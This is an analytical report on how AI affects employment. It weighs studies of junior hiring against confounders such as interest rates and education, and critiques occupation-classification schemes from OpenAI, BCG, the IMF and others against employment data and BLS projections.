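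### Interest rates, overhiring, remote work and education

Several other changes affected office work around the same time as AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of them by comparing occupations that were similar in other respects. The table shows the percentage-point difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25. It covers firms present in the data since 2018, and the confidence intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

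| Factor taken into account | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and higher rates discourage firms from expanding. Controlling for interest rates does not change the estimate, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. The gap also kept widening after rates began to fall. But the measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects the production of goods, so it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected software companies. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the decline in the census records to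 monetary policy.

Firms correcting for overhiring during the pandemic could explain only part of the fall in young people's employment in the most exposed occupations. Relative to the least exposed occupations, this employment rose by 13 percentage points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. It was back at its 2018–19 level by November 2022 and has kept falling since. The results are similar without technology firms or computer occupations, where overhiring was a particular concern.

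This reply to the overhiring argument is good but incomplete, because firms correcting for overhiring can overcorrect. Employment in exposed jobs may also have been weak before language models became widespread. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), an earlier version of the payroll study, reported that exposure did not meaningfully predict young workers' employment in that period, but the 2026 version acknowledges that trends had already diverged to some extent.

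Young workers in these occupations may also suffer whenever hiring slows. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, point to similar relative declines around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, before generative AI existed. The recent decline is unusual because total employment has been growing, but American employers have been hiring and dismissing few people, which makes it harder to find a first job.

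Remote work may make it harder to train beginners, and many exposed jobs can be done from home. Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work substantially weakened the link between AI exposure and employment in data from online profiles and job postings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replicated the method as closely as they could with ADP data and still found a link. Young people's employment also grew more slowly in exposed jobs that usually have to be done in person, such as bank teller and receptionist, which remote work can't easily explain.

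Education is the most serious difficulty. Adjusting for the share of graduates halves the estimate, from 18 points to 9, and makes it statistically uncertain. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so the data contain few comparisons between similar jobs with different exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that education may be how AI affects employment, since AI is good at the written, formal knowledge that universities teach. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of the effect they want to measure. But if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, the smaller estimate is better. They treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

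AI probably explains part of the decline in junior hiring. None of the rival explanations predicts a gap that keeps growing, mainly affects the young and is largest where people use AI to automate tasks. But the part due to AI could be much smaller than 19%.

### Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't

Exposed and unexposed occupations, such as software development and roofing, differ in far more than their use of AI, which makes comparisons between them hard to interpret. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, instead compared people and workplaces within 11 exposed occupations in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupations.

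In Denmark, workers who used chatbots had about the same changes in earnings and hours as similar workers who didn't. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. Effects were also close to zero among daily users. Early-career employment in exposed occupations fell there too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than elsewhere. If AI were directly causing the decline, the workplaces that encouraged its use should have cut junior hiring most.

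AI could still have caused it. About 40% of workers had used chatbots even where employers did nothing to promote them, so the comparison is only between more and less use. Firms may also stop hiring before they introduce AI because they expect to need fewer people. If customers start using AI to do the work themselves, firms lose orders whether or not they use AI. The records end in December 2024, before AI agents became widely used.

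Unlike the payroll study, the Danish survey covers task content. Most chatbot users (85%) spent the time they saved on other work tasks. About 17% of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots took on new tasks because of them, such as checking AI output, compared with 8% at workplaces that did not. Changed tasks with stable headcount and pay fit the reorganised row well. Earnings grew 12 percentage points more for the few users who moved to new occupations than for other employed workers, though people who change jobs voluntarily often do so for better pay.

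A wider European comparison is less clear about tasks. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) initially finds that workers report more tasks lost and more tasks created through technology where more people use AI. The link with lost tasks disappears after allowing for differences between occupations, and the link with new tasks weakens substantially after allowing for differences between countries. Jobs that were already changing may attract more AI users. The Danish evidence is more direct because workers said which new tasks came from chatbots, but they may not know what their jobs would have looked like without chatbots.

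Firms that adopt AI also differ from those that don't. Adopters may already have been growing faster, or they may have bought AI because they couldn't find staff. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using firms' links to universities to estimate AI's effects on employment. Suppose State Street usually recruits from Boston University and BNY Mellon from Wharton. If Boston University starts producing more AI graduates, AI becomes cheaper for State Street to adopt, for reasons unrelated to its need for clerks or analysts. The estimates cover American firms between 2010 and 2023, so most of the AI in the study is older than ChatGPT.

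They identified each firm's AI applications from the CVs of the employees who built them and compared these applications with the tasks in each occupation. Like Ledingham and colleagues in their study of civil service jobs, they measured both average exposure and how concentrated it was in a few tasks. An increase of one standard deviation in average exposure reduced the occupation's share of the firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years. The same increase in concentration raised that share by about 7.5%. An occupation with both increases would therefore lose roughly 7% of its share.

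This is the best causal evidence that the way exposure is distributed across tasks helps distinguish displacement from reorganisation. It covers both headcount and task content, with task content measured by the skills mentioned in job postings. When a task's exposure rose by one standard deviation, skills related to that task appeared about 2% less often in a firm's postings, relative to other skills.

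Firms that adopted AI also grew faster, which largely offset the losses in exposed occupations. But revenue growth doesn't show whether a firm cut prices and sold more, sold something better, or took customers from a rival. In the last case, the occupation as a whole gains nothing. The economy-wide results are shares of total employment, which always add up to 100%, so they can't show whether AI increased or reduced total jobs. Food preparation workers lost share even though AI did little of their work, because their employers rarely adopted AI and so grew more slowly.

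### What a null result rules out

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested whether recent graduates had an unusually hard summer in 2026. Their unemployment rate is normally nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year, so 2026 has to be compared with earlier summers. Fairlie and Wu found no spike in 2026, and no significant increase relative to older graduates or young people without degrees, even when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one. They found some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations with more remote work.

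The finding is compatible with the ADP results. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now works in a restaurant counts as employed in both datasets, but the ADP data also show one fewer worker in an exposed occupation. In the ADP data, young people's employment grew in less exposed occupations almost as fast as it fell in exposed ones, so their total employment fell by only 2%.

A null result can also mean that the data are too imprecise to show an effect. Some surveys found no clear fall in employment in exposed occupations, and Meng and Chen calculated how large a fall those surveys could have missed. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, Americans used generative AI for 4% to 6% of their working hours and reported that it saved them about 1.4% to 2.2% of their total working hours. Even if employers had cut jobs in proportion to all the time saved, employment would be only about 2% lower.

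In one of the comparisons Meng and Chen re-estimated, each hour of AI use saved about 0.36 hours of work, and the employment data could not rule out job losses equivalent to up to 0.39 hours, more than the time saved. In a second comparison, the saving was 0.35 hours and the data could not rule out losses of up to 0.45. Both results are compatible with no job losses and with job losses equal to all the time saved. The calculation assumes that hours of AI use in each occupation are proportional to its observed exposure, and Meng and Chen made some of their choices after seeing the results. If people come to save 10% of their hours, surveys of the same precision should be able to detect job cuts equal to the full saving.

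### A study that could settle a case

To classify one occupation with confidence, researchers would need prices, quantities, hours and task records from the same firms. Those firms would also need to have gained access to AI at different times, for reasons unrelated to their business.

Suppose a software supplier introduces an AI system to bookkeeping firms in 60 towns over two years, choosing the order of the towns at random. It has to randomise by town because a firm that got AI before its neighbour might take the neighbour's customers, which would look like higher demand. Each firm records the price of a standard set of accounts, the number it sells, the hours each set takes, its staff and their pay, and who or what completed each step. The researchers also survey local businesses to find out how many now do their own accounts with AI.

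After a year, they compare the towns that have the system with those still waiting. Here are three possible results, each with a 20% fall in hours per set of accounts:

| Price | Sets sold | Headcount | Sets completed without a bookkeeper | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | +3% | −18% | 20% | At risk |
| −10% | +3% | −18% | 0% | Reorganised |
| −15% | +30% | +4% | 0% | Expanded |

Higher interest rates or a new tax law would affect both groups of towns, so neither could explain differences between them. Junior hiring and pay would show who gained and who lost within the occupation. But a year may be too short for customers to respond fully to lower prices, and once every town has the system, no comparison group remains.

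Existing studies have some of these features. The Alibaba experiments assigned AI to workers at random and recorded every chat, but customers don't pay for those chats. Freelance marketplaces record prices and orders, but clients there choose when to start using AI. Accounting software companies may be best placed to combine these features, because they can release a tool one region at a time and may already hold the invoices and activity logs of thousands of small firms.

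## Which features of an occupation predict its category

Few occupations will ever get a study like that, so an analyst classifying one now has to use features that are already known, such as whether the job requires a licence or whether buyers would want more of its output at a lower price. The table lists nine candidate features, the categories each should distinguish between, and the evidence that it predicts what happens to jobs.

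| Feature | Boundary it should decide | In OpenAI's rule? | Evidence that it predicts outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of exposure | Insulated or not | Yes | Weaker junior hiring in exposed office jobs, little sign in total employment |
| Concentration of exposure in a few tasks | At risk or reorganised | No | A causal study of US firms |
| Number of tasks | At risk or reorganised, and how suddenly jobs go | No | Theoretical models only |
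| Separability of tasks | At risk or reorganised | No | Case histories, such as travel agents |
| Licensing and liability | At risk or reorganised | Yes | Case histories, such as accountants |
| Physical presence | Insulated or not, and at risk or reorganised | Yes | Low AI use in physical jobs, but no better employment record |
| Relationships | At risk or reorganised | Yes | Lower customer ratings when AI handles chats, nothing on employment |
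| Demand limited by price | Expanded or not | Yes, through the net employment effect | Long histories of cloth, steel and cars |
| Fixed budgets or caseloads | Expanded or not | Yes, through the net employment effect | Little beyond a language model's estimates |

### Features that define and features that predict

OpenAI's rule uses six of the nine features to define its categories, so the categories can't show that those features matter. The rule classes lawyers as reorganised rather than at risk because it counts legal accountability as human necessity, and they would stay in that category even if half of them lost their jobs. A researcher could test whether licences protect jobs by comparing employment in US states that license an occupation with employment in states that don't, once AI can do the work. Richmond's reports contain no such comparison.

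The evidence is better for concentration of exposure, which OpenAI's rule does not take into account. Hampole and colleagues found that an occupation kept more of its share of a firm's employment when its AI exposure was concentrated in a few tasks.

Automated use is a tenth possible predictor. In ADP's payroll data, junior employment grew more slowly in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude. But usage data don't cover most tasks. In *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, Steele and Cruz (2026) examined 1.9 million Claude queries from one week in August 2025. Of 17,659 tasks, 15,229 did not appear in the queries, and only 223 leaned strongly towards augmentation, mainly in teaching, counselling and scholarly writing.

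### Frey and Osborne's 47%

Frey and Osborne made the best-known attempt to predict automation from an occupation's features. They labelled 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not, then trained a statistical model to reproduce the labels from nine O*NET ratings. Steele and Cruz list the ratings, which fall into three groups:

- perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in awkward positions
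- creativity: originality and fine arts
- social skill: perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others

The model assigned a probability of automation to each of 702 occupations. Occupations with a probability above 70% employed 47% of American workers. Like OpenAI's 18%, this figure includes everyone in the high-risk occupations, but many readers took it as the share of jobs that would disappear. Frey and Osborne wrote only that computers were likely to replace these occupations "relatively soon".

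The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) concludes that this has not happened. Its main example is accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation, all of which had a probability of at least 97%. US employment in this group grew by 19% in the seven years after the paper appeared, and doubled from 0.6 million in 1990 to 1.2 million in 2024.

The example is less decisive than it looks because the 19% appears to cover everyone in the industry, meaning all employees of firms that sell these services, including receptionists and managers. It doesn't cover a bookkeeper on a factory's payroll, and bookkeeping clerks have lost jobs even as the industry grew.

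Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, argue that AI has since weakened all three barriers. They cite a study in which several language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, while people averaged about 56%. This result makes a job's need for social skill a less reliable sign that AI can't do it, although doing well on such a test isn't the same as calming an angry customer.

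Newer exposure scores therefore rank occupations very differently from older ones. Steele and Cruz compared seven measures and found that Frey and Osborne's had very little in common with the later ones. Frey and Osborne's scores are lower for better-paid jobs, while scores based on language models are higher. A career adviser using the old scores would have steered people away from clerical and manual work and towards writing and analysis, which many newer measures rate as highly exposed.

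### The Chicago Fed's comparison, 2019 to 2024

Broady and colleagues checked both kinds of score against the change in US employment in each occupation between 2019 and 2024. They started with the 40 occupations with the highest AI applicability in Tomlinson and colleagues' Copilot data and the 40 with the lowest, and found Frey and Osborne scores for 70 of the 80.

The table gives the average change for each of Frey and Osborne's risk groups. The last two columns split each group by Copilot applicability and are calculated from the paper's figures for individual occupations. The number of occupations is in brackets.

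| Frey and Osborne's probability | All | High AI applicability | Low AI applicability |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.70 or more) | −3% (36) | −2% (15) | −3% (21) |
| High, without fashion models | −6% (35) | −11% (14) | −3% (21) |
| Moderate (0.30 to 0.70) | −6% (18) | −1% (9) | −11% (9) |
| Low (below 0.30) | +8% (16) | +2% (12) | +27% (4) |

The old scores did less well than the group averages suggest. On average, the low-risk occupations grew and the others shrank, but these averages count every occupation equally, however few people it employs. A 131% rise in the number of people working as models accounts for the whole difference between the high and moderate groups. Without models, both averages are about −6%. Much of the low-risk group's growth comes from prosthodontists, a small dental specialty that grew by 55%. The median low-risk occupation grew by less than 1%.

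Frey and Osborne's risk scores track changes in employment best among occupations that suit Copilot. In this group, excluding people who work as models, employment fell by 11% in high-risk occupations, such as telemarketers and proofreaders, and rose slightly in low-risk ones, such as writers and management analysts. Among manual occupations, the moderate-risk group did worse than the high-risk group. Routine work combined with high AI applicability may therefore be a better warning sign than either alone, though 14 occupations are too few to establish this.

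A draft paper by Zhang and Schintler, in *Navigating Workforce Transformation*, proposes classifying jobs by both Frey and Osborne's score and a measure of exposure to language models. Jobs that score high only on exposure to language models go into an "AI augmentation" zone, and those that score high only on Frey and Osborne's measure go into a "computerized displacement" zone. The labels are based on the assumption that language models help workers and older software replaces them. That was reasonable when chatbots only drafted text, but it is much less so now that AI agents can complete whole tasks.

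The applicability scores work less well as forecasts of job loss. Between 2019 and 2024, total employment rose by 4% in the occupations with the highest scores and fell by 1% in those with the lowest. Broady and colleagues suggest that, in the short run, AI may have acted more as a tool than as a substitute for workers.

This result depends on the starting year. From 2022 to 2024, the years when chatbots spread, employment grew by about 2% in the high-scoring occupations and by nearly 6% in the low-scoring ones. The pandemic also skews that comparison, because the low-scoring occupations were still recovering from it. Neither period provides much evidence about AI's effects, and the paper has no figures from before 2019 to show which occupations were already shrinking.

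Wage growth doesn't distinguish the groups. Wages rose by 26% in the high-risk group, 21% in the moderate-risk group and 22% in the low-risk group. The high-risk figure falls to about 23% if models are excluded from that group.

### OpenAI's usage check

Richmond tested the US classification against actual ChatGPT use, and reported that use is much heavier in at-risk jobs and that this supports the framework. Dividing observed exposure by theoretical exposure shows how much of this difference in use comes from exposure alone.

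| Category | Theoretical exposure | Observed exposure | Share of exposed time in use | Observed exposure if the share were 25% everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 90.0% | 23.8% | 26% | 22.5% |
| Expanded | 72.4% | 22.7% | 31% | 18.1% |
| Reorganised | 67.1% | 14.9% | 22% | 16.8% |
| Insulated | 27.4% | 6.4% | 23% | 6.9% |

Observed exposure is 3.7 times as high in at-risk occupations as in insulated ones. Most of this difference comes from theoretical exposure, which is 3.3 times as high. People use ChatGPT for only a slightly larger share of the exposed work in at-risk occupations. If all workers used it for a quarter of their exposed tasks, regardless of licences, relationships or demand, the four categories would still rank in the same order by observed exposure.

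This partly results from how Richmond built the measure. A task counts towards observed exposure only if the 2023 ratings count it as exposed, so an occupation with 27% theoretical exposure can't have more than 27% observed exposure.

The shares in the fourth column are a fairer test and give the framework little support. Expanded occupations have the highest share, so heavy use isn't a sign of risk. The lower share in reorganised occupations could mean accountability makes professionals cautious, but a gap of four percentage points could equally come from confidential documents, specialised software or the mix of people who have ChatGPT accounts.

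A useful test would compare occupations with the same exposure but different labels. If human necessity matters, AI should complete more work without a person in occupations labelled at risk than in those labelled reorganised, when both have 80% exposure. If demand matters, hiring should be stronger in those labelled expanded. Richmond's unemployment figures can't show these differences, because the rate rose equally in all three exposed categories. The EU labels are even less tested, since Richmond did not compare them with European usage data.

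### How stable OpenAI's labels are

Demand elasticity is the weakest input to OpenAI's rule. Richmond reports that it has almost no correlation with exposure, and concludes that demand adds information that exposure scores miss. That may be true, but the low correlation isn't enough to show it, because randomly chosen elasticities would also be uncorrelated with exposure.

Richmond checks the language model's elasticities against only two published studies. One of them, by Autor and Dorn, makes the general claim that demand for manual work tends to respond weakly to price. Richmond treats the model's estimates for childcare workers, home health aides and housekeepers (0.7 to 0.8) as consistent with that claim, and names home health aides among the least elastic occupations. But these estimates match or exceed the European median, so they are ordinary or slightly high by the framework's own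 standards.

The other is the Wisconsin study of teachers, whose figure is 0.27 to 0.42 higher than the model's. The two figures may not be comparable, because the published one seems to describe the market for teachers, while the model's figure is an estimate of demand for teaching.

An error of that size could easily change an occupation's category. In an occupation with 90% exposure and no human necessity, making workers 10% more productive at the exposed tasks cuts the labour needed per unit by about 8%. If labour is the only cost and buyers receive the whole saving, the occupation is at risk if its elasticity is below 0.94 and expanded if it is above 1. With an estimated elasticity of 0.8, it would move from at risk to expanded if the true figure were 0.27 higher.

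Richmond describes the method in two different ways, which adds to the doubt. According to one appendix, a GPT model made the estimates. According to another, they come from structured rules applied to titles and descriptions, with lower values for health, care and public services and higher ones for sales, travel and entertainment. If the second account is right, the elasticity may mostly reflect whether a job sounds essential or optional.

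The EU report's Finnish check doesn't test whether the labels are correct, because it replaced only the estimated number of workers in each occupation. If Richmond had swapped the labels of nurses and travel agents, the check would not have revealed the mistake.

To check the labels, researchers would need to repeat the estimates with different prompts and different companies' models, then report how often each occupation keeps its category. An occupation classed as at risk in 95 of 100 runs would deserve more confidence than one classed that way in 40. But agreement between models would show only that they encode the same assumptions about the labour market. According to Richmond's US report, a technical appendix will include robustness checks.

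### Boston Consulting Group's segments

The closest rival to OpenAI's framework comes from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on adopting AI. In *AI Will Reshape More Jobs Than It Replaces*, Emerson, Kropp and colleagues (2026) classify about 1,500 roles covering 165 million US jobs. They first estimate how much of each role's working time AI could automate. They treat roles below 40%, the US average, as less likely to face disruption, and these roles make up 57% of jobs. They sort the rest by whether AI replaces or assists the worker and whether demand can grow.

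| | AI mainly assists | AI mainly replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Demand can grow | "Amplified", 5% of jobs | "Divergent", 12% |
| Demand is limited | "Rebalanced", 14% | "Substituted", 12% |

Keeping these questions separate avoids a weakness in OpenAI's rule, which puts occupations with strong demand in the expanded category before considering human necessity. The rule therefore classes European travel agents as expanded, although customers can book without them. BCG's divergent segment covers roles where demand grows but AI does much of the work. Emerson and colleagues put insurance sales agents there. They expect AI to take over quotes and policy comparisons, which junior staff often do, while cheaper service brings in customers who need advice on complicated policies.

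Emerson and colleagues use observed data to assess demand. They relate changes in each industry's prices to changes in its output, and treat persistently high job openings as a sign of unmet demand. This is better than asking a language model, but prices and output can move together for reasons unrelated to buyers' response to price, and an industry's elasticity may be a poor guide to demand for one occupation within it. Job openings may also stay high because the pay is poor.

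OpenAI counts licensing as a reason to keep a person in the job, which protects the occupation, while Emerson and colleagues count it as a barrier to growth, because an occupation that takes years to enter can't expand quickly when demand rises. Both are plausible, since a licence may save lawyers' jobs when demand is flat and limit how many are added when demand is strong.

Emerson and colleagues also estimate job losses, which Richmond does not. For substituted roles, they multiply the number of jobs by the share of work AI can automate. They do the same for divergent roles, then reduce the result by up to half to allow for extra demand. If the average role in both segments were 60% automatable, the loss would be 10.8% to 14.4% of all jobs, in line with their published estimate of 10% to 15% over five years or more. The method assumes that employers cut substituted jobs in proportion to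 the hours automated, which is the most disputed point.

### The IMF's complementarity measure

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) focuses on the boundary between at-risk and reorganised jobs. *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023) adds a complementarity score to the older exposure index by Felten, Raj and Seamans. The score measures how far a job's circumstances make AI likely to support the worker. About 60% of workers in advanced economies, and 40% worldwide, are in high-exposure occupations, according to the IMF (2024). *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market* (Cucio and Hennig, 2025) applies the measures to labour force survey data and finds that the share in the Philippines is around a third.

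The complementarity score covers social, ethical and physical conditions and the level of skill. The IMF uses judges as an example of a highly exposed but shielded occupation. Apart from skill, the score's components overlap heavily with OpenAI's human necessity. Skill matters most for managers, professionals and technicians. It is a doubtful reason to expect protection, because technology can remove the need for it, as computers did for inventory clerks.

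Adding complementarity changes which workers appear vulnerable. Pizzinelli and colleagues found that high earners are more likely to be in exposed occupations, but also more likely to have high complementarity. But the measure does not account for demand. Researchers can use it to suggest that judges will keep their role while AI does more of the preparation, but not to predict whether a cheaper court system would hear more cases and need more judges.

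### An index that discounts exposure by risk

Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, ask what would happen if the AI made a mistake. Four language models scored 2,087 work activities for technical feasibility, from 0 to 3, and for the harm a failure could do, from 1 to 5. Gao and Huang then built each occupation's score in three steps:

1. A table converts the two scores into an automation value for each activity. An activity that AI can do fully scores 1.0 if failure is a minor problem, 0.7 if it could cost a client, 0.3 if it could lead to legal action and 0 if it could kill someone.
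2. A task gets the value of its lowest-scoring activity. If four activities score 1.0 and the fifth scores 0, the task scores 0, although the average is 0.8.
3. The occupation's score is the average of its tasks, weighted by importance.

Only 41 of 923 occupations score at least 0.60, and just over half score below 0.30. Gao and Huang describe most occupations as insulated by risk, but they built this insulation into the calculation by hard-coding a value of zero wherever failure could be fatal, as they acknowledge. Changing the conversion table barely affected the ranking, with rank correlations of at least 0.98, but every version used the same underlying scores for feasibility and harm.

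In a sample of 100 activities, the ratings of 31 experts correlated closely with the language models' scores for feasibility (0.88) but much less with their scores for harm (0.53 for managers and 0.57 for technologists). The two scores also overlap, because the models are instructed to give zero for feasibility to "critical moral and legal final decisions". Legal responsibility can therefore lower an activity's score before the risk discount applies.

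Measuring the cost of mistakes is still useful, because most exposure measures omit it and it could explain why firms leave some work to people even when AI could do it. Insurance premiums or court settlements would be a better source than a language model's estimates, and Gao and Huang suggest using them to recalibrate the index.

### Where the classifications disagree

The table compares OpenAI's labels with BCG's for five occupations. It also shows where Steele and Cruz place the whole field by combining median pay with the average of five exposure measures.

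| Occupation | OpenAI | BCG | Steele and Cruz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | Expanded | Amplified | High pay, high exposure |
| Lawyers | Reorganised | Amplified, for many | High pay, high exposure |
| Teachers | Reorganised, or insulated in some accounts | Largely unchanged | High pay, high exposure |
| Customer service representatives | At risk | Substituted | Lower pay, high exposure |
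| Data entry keyers | At risk | Not named | Lower pay, high exposure |

OpenAI and BCG agree on customer service and, going by OpenAI's US report, on software developers. They disagree about lawyers because they differ on how much demand would grow if prices fell. Richmond says lower prices might bring in few extra clients, while Emerson and colleagues see unmet need for compliance work, regulatory review and contract management. Data on what happens to legal work when fees fall could settle the disagreement.

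The disagreement about teachers comes from how the schemes define exposure. BCG's *AI and the Changing Face of Work* (2026) names teachers among the third of jobs that AI will leave largely unchanged. BCG treats a task as not automatable if it requires emotional intelligence, so a job full of such tasks can be screened out at the start. OpenAI counts exposure first and considers relationships later. The two schemes label teachers differently, but their forecasts for the job may be much the same.

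The other schemes disagree most clearly about data entry. Zhang and Schintler assume that AI has little effect on it and that older software will displace the workers. Gao and Huang give it a score of 0.65, one of their 15 highest. Both expect the job to suffer, but an employer deciding whether to retrain data entry keyers to supervise AI would draw opposite conclusions from the two schemes.

Numerical scores can also be compared with what has happened so far. The employment changes come from the Chicago Fed paper.

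| Occupation | Frey and Osborne | Copilot applicability | Gao and Huang | Employment, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreaders | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.65 | −33% |
| Mathematicians | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.69 | −16% |
| Dishwashers | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.00 | −8% |
| Editors | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.70 | −1% |
| Technical writers | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.67 | +9% |
| Prosthodontists | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.00 | +55% |

The two recent measures give almost the same score to proofreaders, mathematicians, editors and technical writers, whose employment changes ranged from −33% to +9%. They also don't distinguish dishwashers from prosthodontists. Frey and Osborne's scores correctly separate proofreaders from editors but put mathematicians and technical writers in the wrong order.

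Most of this period came before AI could do much of the work, so the newer scores may still prove more accurate. But none of the three scores measures how many tasks a job has or how easily an employer can separate them. Proofreaders and editors, for example, both work on text and have similar exposure, and their jobs differ mainly in the range of tasks. A proofreader corrects finished text, a task that a publisher can easily hand to software or another person. An editor may also choose what to publish, work with writers and restructure drafts.

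## The classification applied sector by sector

Proofreaders and editors often work for the same publisher, but proofreaders are at risk while editors are more likely to see their jobs reorganised. Every large sector has jobs in more than one category, so a single label would be wrong for many of its workers.

Demand for the same occupation's work can also differ between sectors. Suppose an online shop and a public hospital each employ 40 people to answer calls and messages, and AI cuts the time each contact takes by 25%.

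At the shop, customer service makes up 2% of the price of an order. If the shop passes on the whole saving, the price falls by 0.5%. Even with an elasticity of 2, orders rise by only 1%, so the shop needs about 30 people.

The hospital doesn't charge callers, so it has no price to cut. But until now its budget has paid for only 40 staff, who can answer three-quarters of the calls. With AI, the same 40 can answer all of them. The hospital loses ten jobs only if its managers keep leaving a quarter of the calls unanswered and spend the money elsewhere.

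Most of the shop's customers call about a refund or a missing parcel, but a patient who calls the hospital to move an appointment may mention chest pain, and someone has to take responsibility for what happens next. Customer service jobs are therefore at risk in the shop and more likely to be reorganised in the hospital.

Official US projections contain similar contrasts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 4.8% more medical secretaries in 2035 than in 2025 but 5.2% fewer legal secretaries, although both spend much of their time on letters, appointments and records. In its previous projections, for 2024 to 2034, the Bureau expected purchasing agents to become a larger share of staff in the economy as a whole because supply chains are getting more complex. It expected their share to shrink in schools and government because new technology and shared purchasing agreements let fewer people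 do the routine work.

### Twelve sectors in one table

Richmond has published labels for only some of the occupations in the table. The other labels come from applying OpenAI's rule by judgement, without a language model's estimates of elasticity, so they are less certain.

| Sector | At risk | Reorganised | Expanded | Insulated | Deciding feature | What limits demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
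| Office administration | Data entry keyers, typists, payroll clerks | Executive and medical secretaries | Few | Mail carriers | How easily tasks separate | The organisation's own need for paperwork |
| Finance and accounting | Bookkeeping clerks, claims adjusters, credit analysts | Accountants, financial examiners | Insurance sales agents | Few | Who signs and carries the risk | Numbers of transactions, claims and compulsory audits |
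| Law | Legal secretaries, paralegals | Lawyers, judges, court reporters | Few | Bailiffs | Licensing | Disputes and court capacity |
| Software | Programmers, user support specialists | Systems administrators | Developers, data scientists | Equipment installers | Response of demand to price | Uses for software that are worth paying for |
| Media and design | Proofreaders, content writers | Editors, journalists, art directors | Graphic designers | Camera operators | Whether customers do the work themselves | Audiences' time and advertising budgets |
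| Retail and sales | Telemarketers, customer service representatives | Technical sales representatives | Few | Cashiers, stockers | Whether the customer needs advice or goods | Household and business spending |
| Health and care | Medical transcriptionists | Doctors, possibly nurses | Few | Home health aides | Physical presence | Insurance cover, public budgets, numbers of patients |
| Education | Library technicians | Teachers, lecturers | Workplace trainers | Childcare workers | Relationships | Numbers of pupils, public budgets |
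| Construction and repair | Cost estimators, drafters | Architects, construction managers | Renewable energy consultants | Electricians, plumbers | Physical work | Finance, permits, planned projects |
| Transport | Shipping clerks, dispatchers | Logisticians | Few | Drivers | Control of a vehicle | Shipments and journeys |
| Hospitality | Reservation agents | Hotel and restaurant managers | Travel agents, event planners | Cooks, waiters | Physical service | Household incomes and free time |
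| Public administration | Licence clerks | Tax examiners, customs officers, social workers | Few | Firefighters, police officers | Legal authority | Budgets and caseloads |

The expanded category has the fewest occupations. Many highly exposed occupations serve an employer, a court or a caseload whose size doesn't depend much on the price of the work.

### The BLS projections for 2025 to 2035

The projections offer a partial check on these assignments. The table shows expected employment growth in 12 of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 22 occupational groups. The newer figures are from its *Employment Projections* (2026) and the older ones from its *Employment by major occupational group*.

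| Occupational group | 2024–34 | 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | −3.9% | −4.0% |
| Sales | −2.0% | −1.4% |
| Education and libraries | +0.6% | +1.4% |
| Arts, design, entertainment and media | +2.8% | +1.5% |
| Legal | +2.7% | +2.9% |
| Transport and moving goods | +4.1% | +4.3% |
| Food preparation and serving | +3.5% | +4.4% |
| Construction and extraction | +5.2% | +5.1% |
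| Business and financial operations | +5.2% | +5.5% |
| Computer and mathematical | +10.1% | +7.3% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | +7.2% | +8.0% |
| Healthcare support | +12.4% | +13.3% |
| All occupations | +3.1% | +3.5% |

These groups cut across sectors, since a hospital's secretaries count as office staff. The projections broadly fit the classification. Office work, which includes many at-risk occupations, is projected to shrink most, and hands-on care to grow most. But this pattern would look much the same without AI, because the projections also reflect ageing, online shopping and older kinds of automation.

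Ageing explains much of the growth in care jobs. BLS expects 847,300 more home health and personal care aides, about one in seven of the jobs it expects the economy to add. According to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026), ageing also slows employment growth overall, and other reports point to the drop in immigration.

Older automation explains part of the decline in office work. The four occupations with the fastest projected declines are typists (−34%), telephone operators (−28%), switchboard operators (−26%) and data entry keyers (−26%). TechInformed reports that BLS attributes the losses among both kinds of operator to automated phone systems, and those among data entry keyers to a mixture of AI, mobile data capture and software that reads printed text.

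Exposure alone doesn't determine whether an occupation grows. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) places both customer service representatives and web developers at its highest exposure level, but projects that employment will fall 5.3% for the representatives and grow 3.8% for the developers. The BLS's *Web Developers and Digital Designers* explains that retailers need more web developers as they sell more online, though AI may soften this growth by making developers more productive and letting people in other occupations do basic web work. For customer service representatives, BLS expects computers to handle more of the conversations. Online shopping should also generate more customer questions, but BLS evidently doesn't expect enough of them to prevent the decline in employment.

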